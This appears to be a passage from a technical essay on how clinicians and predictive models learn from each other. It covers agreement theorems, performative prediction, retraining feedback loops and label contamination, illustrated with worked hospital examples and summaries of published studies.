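Suppose that the hospital records the doctor's final diagnosis as the outcome instead. The theorem still applies, because it makes no assumptions about where outcomes come from. If both parties are conversation-calibrated against the diagnoses, they will still reach agreement, and the measured error will still fall. But the error is now measured against the doctor's opinion. If 30 of 100 similar patients have a blood clot and doctors recognize 20 of them, the doctor and the model can agree on 20% and pass every test in the protocol. The doctor can also meet her side of the condition very easily, since her estimates only have to match her own later diagnoses.

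A diagnosis from an independent specialist would be better, though it would not expose mistakes that both doctors share.

### Two findings that mean nothing alone

Even with true outcomes, two parties can agree and still fail to use what they know. Suppose one drug raises a patient's potassium and another lowers it. Taking exactly one is dangerous, but taking both or neither is safe. Half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other. The model has access to the hospital record, which shows whether a patient takes the first drug. Patients buy the second over the counter and mention it only to the doctor.

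| First drug | Second drug | In danger? | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | With both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| No | No | No | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If the first drug is in the record, the patient is in danger only if he doesn't take the second, which has a 50% chance. If it isn't in the record, he is in danger only if he does take the second, which also has a 50% chance. The doctor reasons the same way from the second drug and also estimates 50%. They agree immediately, and neither learns anything from the other's estimate. All of Aumann's premises can hold, and both parties are perfectly conversation-calibrated, since half of the patients they put at 50% are in danger. Their average squared error is 0.25, and neither further rounds nor more patients would lower it,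 although they could reduce it to zero by combining what they know.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that exchanging estimates could miss the answer that pooling information would give, but they proved that such cases are rare. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose that 60% of patients take the first drug. The doctor's estimate is now 40% for patients who take the second drug and 60% for those who don't, so her estimate reveals which group the patient is in. Combining this with the model's data gives the pooled answer. But if 50.1% take the first drug, her two estimates are 49.9% and 50.1%. Perfect Bayesians would notice the difference, but a doctor who rounds to the nearest 5% would say 50% every time, so near-ties can do as much harm in practice as exact ties.

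Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use an abstract version of this example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* and identify a condition that rules it out. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other. For example, a second scan adds little if the first has already shown the same shadow. The facts about the two drugs are instead complements, because each is worthless alone but removes all doubt once you know the other. The researchers prove that Bayesians who nearly agree are also nearly accurate if their information consists of substitutes in every subgroup of cases that their messages could single out.

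Here, "accurate" means close to the estimate that the parties would reach by pooling their information. If both start from the same mistaken prior, that estimate can still be wrong about the patient. The meaning of "nearly agree" also matters for rare events. If a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 1 in 10,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 100, their estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but the model's is a hundred times the doctor's. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend their results to measures of distance under which such a gap is large.

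### Matching a predictor with both parties' data

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a way to guarantee accuracy without assuming perfect reasoners. The parties still exchange estimates and learn the outcome after each patient, but each has to do more than stay calibrated.

Suppose the model gave each of 200 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, the doctor then answered 50% for each, and 100 of them deteriorated. Her answers were calibrated. But if half of the 200 had cold skin, which only she could feel, and 70 of that half deteriorated compared with 30 of the other half, she would have done better to answer 70% for the patients with cold skin and 30% for the rest.

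Conversation swap regret measures this kind of missed opportunity. For each pair of estimates, one from each party, it compares the squared error of a party's estimates with that of the best available rule using only that party's own data. In the example, the doctor's answers have an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the rule based on cold skin. A party has no conversation swap regret if no such rule would have done better for any pair.

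Collina and colleagues also need an assumption they call weak learning. Suppose a rule that uses both parties' data predicts better for some group of patients than giving them all the same estimate. Then at least one party must have a rule based on its own data that also does better, even if only slightly.

If both conditions hold and the conversations are long enough, the final estimates are on average about as accurate as those of the best joint rule. This is because the conversations eventually reach a round where the estimates have almost no swap regret for either party. If a joint rule were clearly better than these estimates, it would be better within some group of patients who all received the same estimate. By weak learning, one party would then have its own rule that beat that estimate, which contradicts its low swap regret. Later rounds can only reduce the error.

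Weak learning holds when the joint rule adds a score from the model's data to a score from the doctor's, as linear risk scores do. It fails in the two-drug example because the danger depends on how the parties' facts combine. The best additive score there gives every patient a 50% risk, so the doctor and the model match it immediately without improving their predictions.

A single exchange is not enough, even when the best joint rule is linear. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which each party makes the best possible estimate from its own data, but no formula for combining the two estimates matches the best joint rule. A hospital that just averaged the model's score with the doctor's first impression could therefore lose information.

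An algorithm can keep the model's regret low, but the doctor would have to keep hers low by herself. For each of the model's estimates, she would need to find every useful pattern in her observations that she wasn't already using, and nobody has shown that doctors can do this.

### Saying something other than an estimate

With the two drugs, the doctor could have solved the problem by telling the model whether the patient took the second one. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies short messages like this, and one of its examples is a physician working with a diagnostic model. It shows that agreement can be a poor reason to stop communicating. In some cases where c bits of communication would be enough for a perfect decision, the parties immediately agree on an action but achieve a benefit of only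 2^(−c/2), on a scale where the maximum is 1. For c = 10, that is about 0.03.

The parties could instead continue until further exchange would never change the agreed action, which the researchers call lasting agreement. Lasting agreement guarantees a benefit of at least 2^(−c/2), but reaching it can take far more communication than if each party described everything it had seen.

Their alternative is an algorithm that plans the conversation in advance. It sorts each party's possible observations into a few groups, chosen to preserve nearly all the information a short conversation could use. The parties then report only which groups their observations belong to. If a short, useful conversation exists, the algorithm can find one nearly as good, whose length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. This covers every case where weak learning holds, and some where it doesn't. However,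 the algorithm needs to know how often each combination of observations occurs and how well each action would turn out, and hospitals don't have these figures for bedside impressions that nobody records.

### Tests on software

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested conversation calibration on pairs of AI systems. They began with a theoretical example of why exchanging probabilities can be better than exchanging actions. In clinical terms, suppose the model has findings 1 and 3 and the doctor has finding 2. A patient's risk starts at 50% and moves up or down by 20 points depending on finding 1, by 15 depending on findings 1 and 2 together, and by 10 depending on all three.

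If finding 1 is worrying, the model gives 70%. The doctor can work out finding 1 from this and answers 85% or 55%. Her answer reveals finding 2, so the model can make the last adjustment. But if they exchange only "treat" or "don't treat", with a threshold of 50%, the doctor will say "treat" at both 85% and 55%, and the model gets no information about finding 2. In a quarter of cases they settle on the wrong action, for example by treating a patient whose risk is really 45%. Agreement on a treatment may therefore be quicker to reach, but it can leave more information unused.

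In the experiments, two agents each saw half of a small maze and took turns communicating about the next move. When the agents were small neural networks trained for the task, exchanging probabilities worked better than exchanging moves. The researchers then distorted the probabilities by making them too confident and pulling them toward the other agent's last estimate. Performance collapsed, but a correction fitted to known right answers restored nearly all of it, as long as the correction used both the agent's current estimate and the one it had just received.

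This suggests that a hospital could partly correct for doctors who lean toward the model's score, if it recorded the score they saw and had verified outcomes for fitting the correction. The supporting theorem requires the doctor's estimate to depend at least partly on her own evidence, because if she copies the score, her estimate contains none of that evidence to recover.

The researchers also tested four language models, including GPT-5. For three of them, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the share of mazes solved after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities. Some of this gain had little to do with sharing information, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For one model, a rule that replaced "up" and "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" did about as well as the correction,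 while for GPT-5 the correction did slightly better than the rule.

Sharing more information didn't necessarily help. The researchers tested two models by passing each agent's full responses to its partner. The pairs solved almost no mazes, even though one of the models could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. These were small or older models by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may make better use of long messages.

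Other recent work changes the form of the exchange. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), each party in a network learns only once, then passes its predictions to the next. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) lets users set rules for the collaboration. An online algorithm enforces these rules over a series of conversations by controlling the sets of possible answers the AI offers.

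There seem to be no published tests of conversation calibration with clinicians. Measuring it for even one doctor would be difficult. If she and the model both rounded their estimates to the nearest 10%, each round would have 121 possible pairs of estimates. A thousand patients would average about eight per pair, too few to tell whether the patients she puts at 60% deteriorate 60% of the time or only 40%.

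## When repeated learning settles, and whether it settles on the truth

The agreement theorems cover conversations about one patient at a time, after which the parties learn the outcome. The exchange is slower when a hospital retrains its model on clinicians' records. Each version of the model influences the next batch of records, which in turn shapes the next version. This process may go on changing the model forever, or it may reach a stable point, where further retraining changes nothing even though the model may still be wrong.

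Most knowledge about stable points comes from theorems. The main experiment involved members of the public solving packing puzzles, and no clinicians.

### A condition for settling

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory of retraining when predictions influence the data. Its biased-coin example has a simple clinical version. Suppose 70% of patients with fast breathing are recorded as deteriorating when the model puts their risk at 50%. For every 10 percentage points the model adds to its estimate, doctors transfer a few more of these patients, and the recorded rate rises by 1 point.

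A model that starts with an estimate of 50% leads to records showing a rate of 70%. Retrained on those records, it estimates 70%, and the new records show 72%. After the next retraining, they show 72.2%. Each round reduces the gap between the estimate and its final value to a tenth of its previous size. The estimate settles just above 72.2%, where it equals the recorded rate.

In general, let θ stand for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) for the data the hospital collects while using it. A model is stable if no other model fits D(θ) better. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

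ε < γ / β

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity | How much the data can change for a given change in the model | How different next month's records will look if engineers give breathing rate more weight. It is near zero if nobody reads the score |
| γ | Strong convexity | How sharply the training error curves upward around the best fit | How firmly the records pin down the model. It is low if very different models fit almost equally well |
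| β | Smoothness | How fast the slope of the error can change when a record or the model changes | How hard a small change in the records can pull on the fit |

In the breathing example, γ and β are equal because the loss is squared error, so ε must be below 1. Here ε is 0.1, because the recorded rate changes by a tenth of any change in the estimate.

The requirement on γ is stricter than it looks because it applies to the error on every record. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the usual errors for linear and logistic regression don't meet it unless developers add a penalty on large weights. Neural networks generally don't meet it either. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement by measuring sensitivity differently.

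The ratio εβ/γ also limits how slowly retraining converges. If it is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable point. At 0.9, halving the distance can take about 7 rounds, and at 0.99 about 69, or nearly six years of monthly retraining. Once the ratio reaches 1, retraining may never settle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past this limit, finding a stable point by any method can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a complicated game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This is a worst case for models with many parameters, and a stable point might be much easier to find for a particular hospital's model.

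### Stable and best

The model in the breathing example is perfectly calibrated to the records when it predicts 72.2%. A prediction of 75% would overstate the risk, because the recorded rate would be only 72.5%. But its average squared error would be slightly lower, 0.2000 compared with 0.2006, because the higher prediction would prompt more transfers and so make the records a little easier to predict.

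Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. They prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex, sensitivity is low and a small change in a record has a limited effect on the error. But "optimal" here refers only to prediction, and neither model in the example accounts for whether the extra transfers helped patients.

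### Doctors who treat above a threshold

The convergence condition requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Farina and Perdomo note that this condition fails when people act on a threshold, as doctors often do. If the threshold for treatment is 30%, for example, a patient whose score rises from 29% to 31% may become eligible.

Suppose doctors treat a group of similar patients whenever the model puts their risk at 30% or more. With treatment 10% deteriorate, and without it 60% do. No single estimate is stable, because any figure of 30% or more produces records showing 10%, and any lower figure produces records showing 60%. If the first version says 60%, the later ones depend on which records the engineers use:

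| Retrained on | Next six estimates |
|---|---|
| The latest batch only | 10%, 60%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 60% |
| All batches so far | 10%, 35%, 27%, 35%, 30%, 27% |

Using all the data makes the swings smaller, and the estimate gradually converges to 30%. Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the hospital picks at random among the successive versions of the model, the mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have predicted better on the data the mixture produced. This holds no matter how the data respond to the model.

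This kind of stability can mean poor care. In the example, the loop settles with about 40% of batches untreated, although treatment cuts everyone's risk from 60% to 10%. The model's predicted risk of 30% is still accurate on average.

A hospital may also have to release a great many versions to get there. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, present a faster method, which needs on the order of

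d × log(1 / tolerance)

releases, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 97 weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 450, ignoring constants and smaller factors. At one release a month, it would take 37 years. They also prove that when the tolerance is this small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

These theorems treat the records as correct. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) instead assume that each case has a correct answer, which the model's owner can't see and which may differ from the record. People make decisions with the model's help, and the owner trains the next version on those decisions.

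The central tool is the collaborative characteristic function. For each level of model quality, it gives the average quality of the decisions people make with that model's help. Its graph has model quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of assisted decisions on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the 45-degree line.

Suppose a hospital releases a model that is right in 65% of cases, and doctors who use it are right in 75%, so the curve is above the line. If the next version learns the doctors' diagnoses perfectly, it will also be right in 75% of cases. Doctors who use that version may reach 80%, which then becomes the accuracy of the following version. The loop settles where the curve meets the line, because at that point doctors who use the model are right as often as the model alone.

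Sühr and colleagues prove two propositions about this process:

1. Collaborative improvement. If the curve is never below the line, quality never falls from one version to the next, and the loop eventually reaches a stable point.
2. Collaborative harm. If the curve is never above the line, quality never rises, and the loop again reaches a stable point.

The proofs rely on quality having a maximum, a minimum and a smallest change that counts. Quality that moves in only one direction must therefore stop changing after a limited number of steps.

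A real curve might cross the line several times. Suppose it rises steadily and crosses the line at 60%, 75% and 90%, staying below the line between the first two points and above it between the last two. A model released at 76% would climb toward 90%, while one released at 74% would sink toward 60%, so the hospital's choice of first model could matter more than years of retraining.

The curve is a simplification, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge. Two equally accurate models can affect doctors differently, for example if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes plausible ones. Each new version of the model will also learn imperfectly from the doctors' diagnoses. If it is 3 points less accurate than those diagnoses, doctors have to improve on the previous version's accuracy by more than 3 points for the new version to be better.

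### Why improvement and decline look alike

Suppose two hospitals start with the same model. At hospital A, the accuracy of assisted doctors is halfway between the model's accuracy and 85%. At hospital B, it is halfway between the model's accuracy and 45%, perhaps because the model draws doctors' attention to the wrong findings.

| Version | True accuracy at A | True accuracy at B | Match with the doctors' labels at either hospital |
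|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | – |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Neither hospital can see the values in the two middle columns. Each sees that its model reproduces its doctors' diagnoses perfectly and that the doctors overrule the model less and less. The rate of overruling could be identical at the two hospitals, so neither that rate nor the model's agreement with the diagnoses would show which hospital is getting worse.

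Experiments outside hospitals show that the choice of labels can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels on a subjective text-labeling task with those of human reviewers. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 out of 1 when the reviewers had worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions, although the model had not improved.

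The evidence is weaker in medical imaging. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an imperfect AI trained on a public repository's labels. The students' accuracy, measured against those labels, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and classed 23 of them as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance.

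Baltay and colleagues found that the apparent benefit was concentrated on the indeterminate images. However, the estimated effects under the two standards were fairly similar (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16), and dropping nearly half the images makes any effect harder to detect. Members of the new panel also often disagreed. The study doesn't show that the improvement was false, but it is a good reason to check the labels before crediting an AI with an improvement.

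### An experiment with knapsacks

To estimate a characteristic function, researchers need a task with known correct answers. Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. A computer can find the best set, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the highest possible value.

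They recruited people online in the UK, and 1,408 completed the study, each solving ten problems. The analysis excluded those who reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289. Of these, 776 saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

People working without a model scored 90.9%. With the weakest model they scored 89.4%, far above the model's 72%. With the best model, which scored 92%, they did about half a percentage point better than the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate a stable point near 92%. By their estimate, a firm could start with a model much worse than its staff and still end up with slightly better results than the staff achieve alone.

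The location of the stable point is uncertain. Failing to detect an improvement at 92% doesn't prove there was none, and if the half-point gain is real, the loop would keep improving. When measured by how often they found the best possible set, people improved on all six models, so there was no stable point within the range tested.

Participants sometimes submitted answers worse than the model's recommendation, even though the screen showed the value of both. If they had always submitted the better of the two, the curve and the stable point would have been higher. The researchers tested higher bonuses only on people working without a model, and found no detectable difference. A doctor would find the comparison much harder, because doctors aren't shown which of two diagnoses is closer to the truth.

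The researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers, tested each model once, and joined the results with straight lines, so they never ran the loop itself. Retraining on people's answers might have produced models with different mistakes, and people might have responded to those differently. The experiment also included no clinicians. The result shows that a loop of this kind could settle at a good level on one puzzle, but the shape of the curve for any diagnosis is unknown.

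### Two learners and one risk

An invented example can show what happens when a clinician also learns from the model. Suppose that the true risk for some group of patients is 30%. The clinician starts out believing it is 22%, and the model starts at 10%. In each round:

- the clinician reports the average of her belief and the model's estimate
- the model adopts her report as its new estimate
- her own belief moves a tenth of the way toward the model's previous estimate

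| Round | Clinician's belief | Model's estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.0% | 10.0% | 12.0 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 16.0% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 20.3% | 18.4% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 0.3 |

The gap between the clinician's and the model's estimates shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, and both estimates approach 20%. After four rounds they agree almost perfectly, but both are about 10 percentage points too low, and the clinician is further from the truth than when she started.

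This is a small case of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average one another's opinions. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, show that everyone in such a group, if suitably connected, ends up at the same weighted average of the starting opinions. The weights depend only on how people listen to one another. Here the clinician's starting belief has a weight of five-sixths and the model's has one-sixth:

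(5/6) × 22% + (1/6) × 10% = 20%

Her belief gets more weight because she changes it slowly, whether or not she is better informed. If she never changed it, both would settle at 22%. A weighted average always lies within the range of the opinions averaged, so no weights could have brought these two to 30%.

### Adding verified outcomes

Now suppose the hospital obtains verified outcomes, which show the true rate of 30%. In each update, the model gives these outcomes a weight of 10% and the clinician's report a weight of 90%. Everything else stays the same.

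| Round | Clinician's belief | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| 44 | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| 100 | 27.9% | 28.3% |

The clinician's belief and the model's estimate can now settle only at 30%. The clinician's belief stops changing only when it equals the model's estimate, and the model's estimate can then stop changing only if it equals the outcome rate.

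But the model and the clinician approach the truth slowly. They are within half a point of each other after two rounds, while the remaining error takes about 44 rounds to halve, or more than three and a half years with monthly retraining. The clinician's belief gets worse at first and takes 15 rounds to return to 22%. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of success, because it appears when the system has barely begun to learn from the outcomes.

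The shared error falls by only about a sixtieth per round because the outcomes remove about a tenth of the model's error each time, and the model has about a sixth of the influence on the shared belief. Raising the weight on outcomes to 50% would cut the halving time to about 11 rounds. With a weight of 100%, the model would reach 30% at once, but the clinician's error would still take about 7 rounds to halve, because she moves only a tenth of the way toward the model's estimate each round.

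The outcomes here do not change in response to the participants' judgments, and those judgments eventually come to agree with the outcomes. A senior doctor who never changed their opinion would have the same effect, whether right or wrong, if the model used that opinion in the same way.

Convergence also depends on regular access to the truth. *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network* (2016) studies a group whose members learn from one another and sometimes from the truth itself. It proves that they all converge on the truth if each member hears it at least once in every period of some fixed length. More frequent access gives a faster guaranteed rate of convergence. Hearing the truth infinitely often does not guarantee convergence if the gaps can keep growing, as they might if a hospital audited its model every month at first and then less and less often.

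### What keeps a loop from settling

In both versions of the example, the patients, the clinician and the rules stay the same. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues similarly assumes that the same model would produce the same data whenever a hospital used it. But on a ward, a new virus or a change in referrals can move the stable point while the model is still approaching it. If the true risk in the example with verified outcomes kept rising by 0.1 points per round, the model and the clinician would stay within a point of each other, but the model would remain about 5.5 points behind the true risk and the clinician about 6.5.

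Staff changes can also disturb an agreement. Suppose the clinician and the model have settled on a risk of 20% without verified outcomes, and a new clinician who believes the risk is 26% replaces the first. The new clinician and the model will settle at 25%, although nothing about the patients has changed. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), which studies groups whose members average their values in pairs, shows that full consensus is impossible if new members keep arriving. *Average Consensus over Directed Networks in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Acknowledgement Feedback* (2024) simulated a related system and found that the error shrank while membership was fixed and jumped whenever a member joined or left. Something similar might happen in hospitals where junior doctors rotate every few months.

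Limited data adds noise to every round. If the true rate is 30%, the rate in a batch of 100 patients will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, so a model refitted to each batch will keep moving even if the true rate stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples still gets close to the stable point and stays there, provided that sensitivity is below half the usual limit and the batches are large enough. The batch size their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record. With ten variables, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a target distance of 0.1, it is on the order of ten trillion patients. Farina and Perdomo's results for mixtures of models avoid this exponential growth, but they require choosing among versions of the model at random.

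Finally, updates that are too large can keep the model's estimate from settling. Suppose the stable estimate is 30%, and each point above it prompts enough early treatment to lower the recorded rate by 1.5 points, while each point below it has the opposite effect. If the model predicts 34%, the records will show 24%. If engineers refit it completely to each new set of records, its estimate will move to 24%, then 39%, then 16.5%, swinging more widely each time. If they move it only a fifth of the way toward the records each time, it will go from 34% to 32%, 31% and 30.5%.

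Small steps don't help if the records amplify the model's error in the same direction. If each point above 30% instead raised the recorded rate by 1.5 points, a model at 34% would produce records showing 36%. Moving the model a fifth of the way toward the records at each update would take it to 34.4% and then 34.8%, so it would still drift away from the stable point of 30%, only more slowly. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that once sensitivity reaches the limit γ/β, gradual updating can fail to converge whatever step sizes the engineers choose.

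## How clinician and model reinforce each other's errors

A clinician and a model that learn from each other can settle on a wrong answer because nothing in the loop supplies the right one, but they can also make each other worse. If a doctor repeats the model's prediction, the model may be updated as if that were new evidence. It may also be trained on labels that doctors entered after reading its output, or on outcomes that its predictions helped cause. Doctors who work with a model for months may pick up its mistakes or lose some of their own skill.

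Studies in live care have recorded parts of this loop. Alerts change treatment, and one study found that doctors working without AI detected fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before. Evidence on the effects of then retraining the model comes almost entirely from simulations, and nobody seems to have observed a complete loop going wrong in a hospital.

### The same evidence counted twice

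Suppose again that 20% of patients like the man with pneumonia deteriorate, and that his record raises the model's estimate to 43%. The doctor has nothing to add, so she enters 43% as well. The model's update rule treats her estimates as independent evidence. She has apparently gone from 20% to 43%, which triples the odds, so the model triples its own odds too, raising its estimate from 43% to 69%. If she then enters 69%, the rule counts that rise as further evidence.

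| Round | Doctor enters | Apparent new evidence | Model's new odds | Model's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | Odds × 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | Odds × 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | Odds × 3 | 20.25 | 95% |

Nobody has learned anything about the patient since the first reading. The same thing can happen in a single step if a nurse, a junior doctor and a consultant all read 43% on the screen and enter it. A rule that counts these as three independent opinions multiplies the odds by 27 and also gives 95%.

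Repetition can also make the estimate too low. If the record lowers the model's estimate from 20% to 10%, and the clinician and model then repeat that evidence for two rounds, the estimate falls to about 2% and everyone may overlook a sick patient.

Giving the doctor's opinion less weight helps only partly. If the rule counts each apparent finding at half strength on the logarithmic scale, the estimate rises more slowly and stops at 69%, which is still 26 points too high. The rule should instead compare the odds she entered with the odds she had just seen. Here they are equal, so her answer should not change the estimate.

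Even that assumes the doctor's 43% means she had nothing to add. She may have examined the man and found that he looked well, which is also evidence. In the earlier example, 40% of deteriorating patients looked gray, compared with 20% of stable ones. If he doesn't look gray, the estimate should fall from 43% to 36%. If the doctor repeats the model's number out of habit, her estimate leaves out what she saw.

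No one seems to have reported this spiral in live care. The nearest evidence is Zeng and Zhang's experiment, in which language models' estimates shifted toward an invented earlier estimate even though the patient's data had not changed. Some systems may avoid the problem. If a model learned from verified outcomes how much weight to give a doctor's figures, it would give repeated figures no extra weight, because they predict nothing new. But if it learned from the doctor's own final diagnoses, her repeated figures might appear very informative.

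### Training on labels the model has influenced

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when a model's false alarms end up in its training data. They used 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation could change the recorded outcome from survival to death, as if a doctor had believed the prediction and given palliative care instead of treatment. The probability of this change represented the doctors' trust in the model and ranged from 50% to 100%.

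No clinicians took part, and these labels were altered outcomes rather than doctors' opinions. But a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis and typed it into the record would affect training in the same way.

The number of recorded deaths can grow quickly because most patients survive. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model with a false alarm rate of 20%, the starting rate in the main simulations, wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. With complete trust, the next training set records 280 deaths, most of which are the model's errors. With 50% trust, it records 190.

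Under complete trust, the false alarm rate on unaltered test patients kept rising as the updates continued. The AUC of a logistic regression model stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. The AUC was stable because the ranking of patients hardly changed, even as more survivors crossed the alarm threshold.

The method of updating mattered a great deal. Adam and colleagues compared several:

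- The false alarm rate rose fastest when the model took one small learning step on the latest batch only, which is the closest of their methods to online learning.
- Refitting the model on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had found it the best way to keep up with a change in the hospital's record system.
- The rate rose least when updates used all the data, including the original training set, because many correct labels then diluted the false ones.

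In another comparison, a model last trained on 1997 data did worse than one updated every year on clean labels, but better than one updated every year on contaminated labels. A hospital therefore can't know whether updating its model will help unless it knows whether its labels are contaminated.

Skeptical doctors slowed the growth in false alarms. In some simulations, doctors also trusted the model less as its false alarm rate rose. This worked for one type of model but not for another, whose false alarm rate on the original patients fell even as the model deteriorated, so the simulated doctors trusted it more. Real doctors would be even worse off, because they have no uncontaminated patients to check a model on.

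In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues studied the extreme case in which every false alarm becomes a positive label. A model updated on these labels eventually predicts its own past outputs instead of patients' outcomes. Larger neural networks deteriorated more when the false alarm rate was high, because they could fit the false labels more closely. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone the results, can't reveal this problem, because unseen predictions can't alter the labels.

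One comparison in the 2022 paper suggests that human correction helps more than the number of errors caught would imply. The paper compared a model with a 20% false alarm rate, where simulated people caught half the errors, to a model with a 10% rate and no human correction. The first model kept more of its accuracy, although both produced about the same number of false labels at first. The second model had a lower rate because it used a higher threshold, which removes borderline errors but leaves the most confident ones. The simulated people caught errors at random, including confident ones.

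### Which errors experts catch

In a laboratory study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found that real experts don't catch errors at random. Eighteen clinicians, most of them senior medical students, marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. Some saw ten suggested concepts for each term they marked.

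At first sight, they handled the suggestions well. When the list usually contained the right answer, they mostly chose from it. For terms on which the algorithm did poorly, where the list lacked the right answer, they searched for themselves more than 80% of the time. Suggestions also cut the typical time per term from six seconds to three.

The researchers then removed right answers from the lists for terms that the algorithm normally got right. The clinicians searched only 73% of the time, and many settled for a concept that was close but wrong. They labeled 53% of these terms correctly, compared with 76% for colleagues who had seen the full lists or no suggestions. The clinicians seem to have learned which terms the algorithm handled well and checked its suggestions for those terms less carefully. If a hospital trained the next version on their labels, the algorithm's rare mistakes on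 easy terms would be the most likely to persist.

In a second stage, the software marked and labeled many terms in advance. The clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they were a little slower to reject terms that shouldn't have been marked at all, and they added fewer terms of their own, though they believed they were being thorough. These omissions could do lasting damage if the clinicians' labels are used to train the next model, because the training data wouldn't distinguish a term they missed from one that needs no label.

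Levy and colleagues did not retrain a model, so their study shows how contaminated labels could arise but does not measure how much harm they would do. The clinicians' mistakes followed a different pattern from the algorithm's, so their labels still contained information the algorithm lacked, which gives some grounds for optimism.

Medicine can produce similar loops without any model. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to show how research on diagnosed cases can reinforce errors in diagnosis. For example, if doctors recognize a disease mainly in men, the disease will seem to affect mainly men in a study of their diagnosed patients, and doctors who read the study may miss it in even more women.

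### Predictions that come true

A clinician and a model can reinforce each other's errors even when every label is correct, because the prediction can change what happens to the patient. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned of this risk in systems that learn continuously, in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. If a system predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, clinicians may give them palliative care instead of treatment meant to cure them. Their deaths then enter the training data as evidence that the prediction was right.

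*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients whose chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years in which no such patient gets ECMO, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a survival rate of 0% for these patients.

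Staff recorded the deaths in this example correctly, and the records don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they only show how patients fare without ECMO, while the hospital needs to know how they would fare with it. If better machines raised the survival rate with ECMO to 30%, the hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because none of these patients would receive ECMO.

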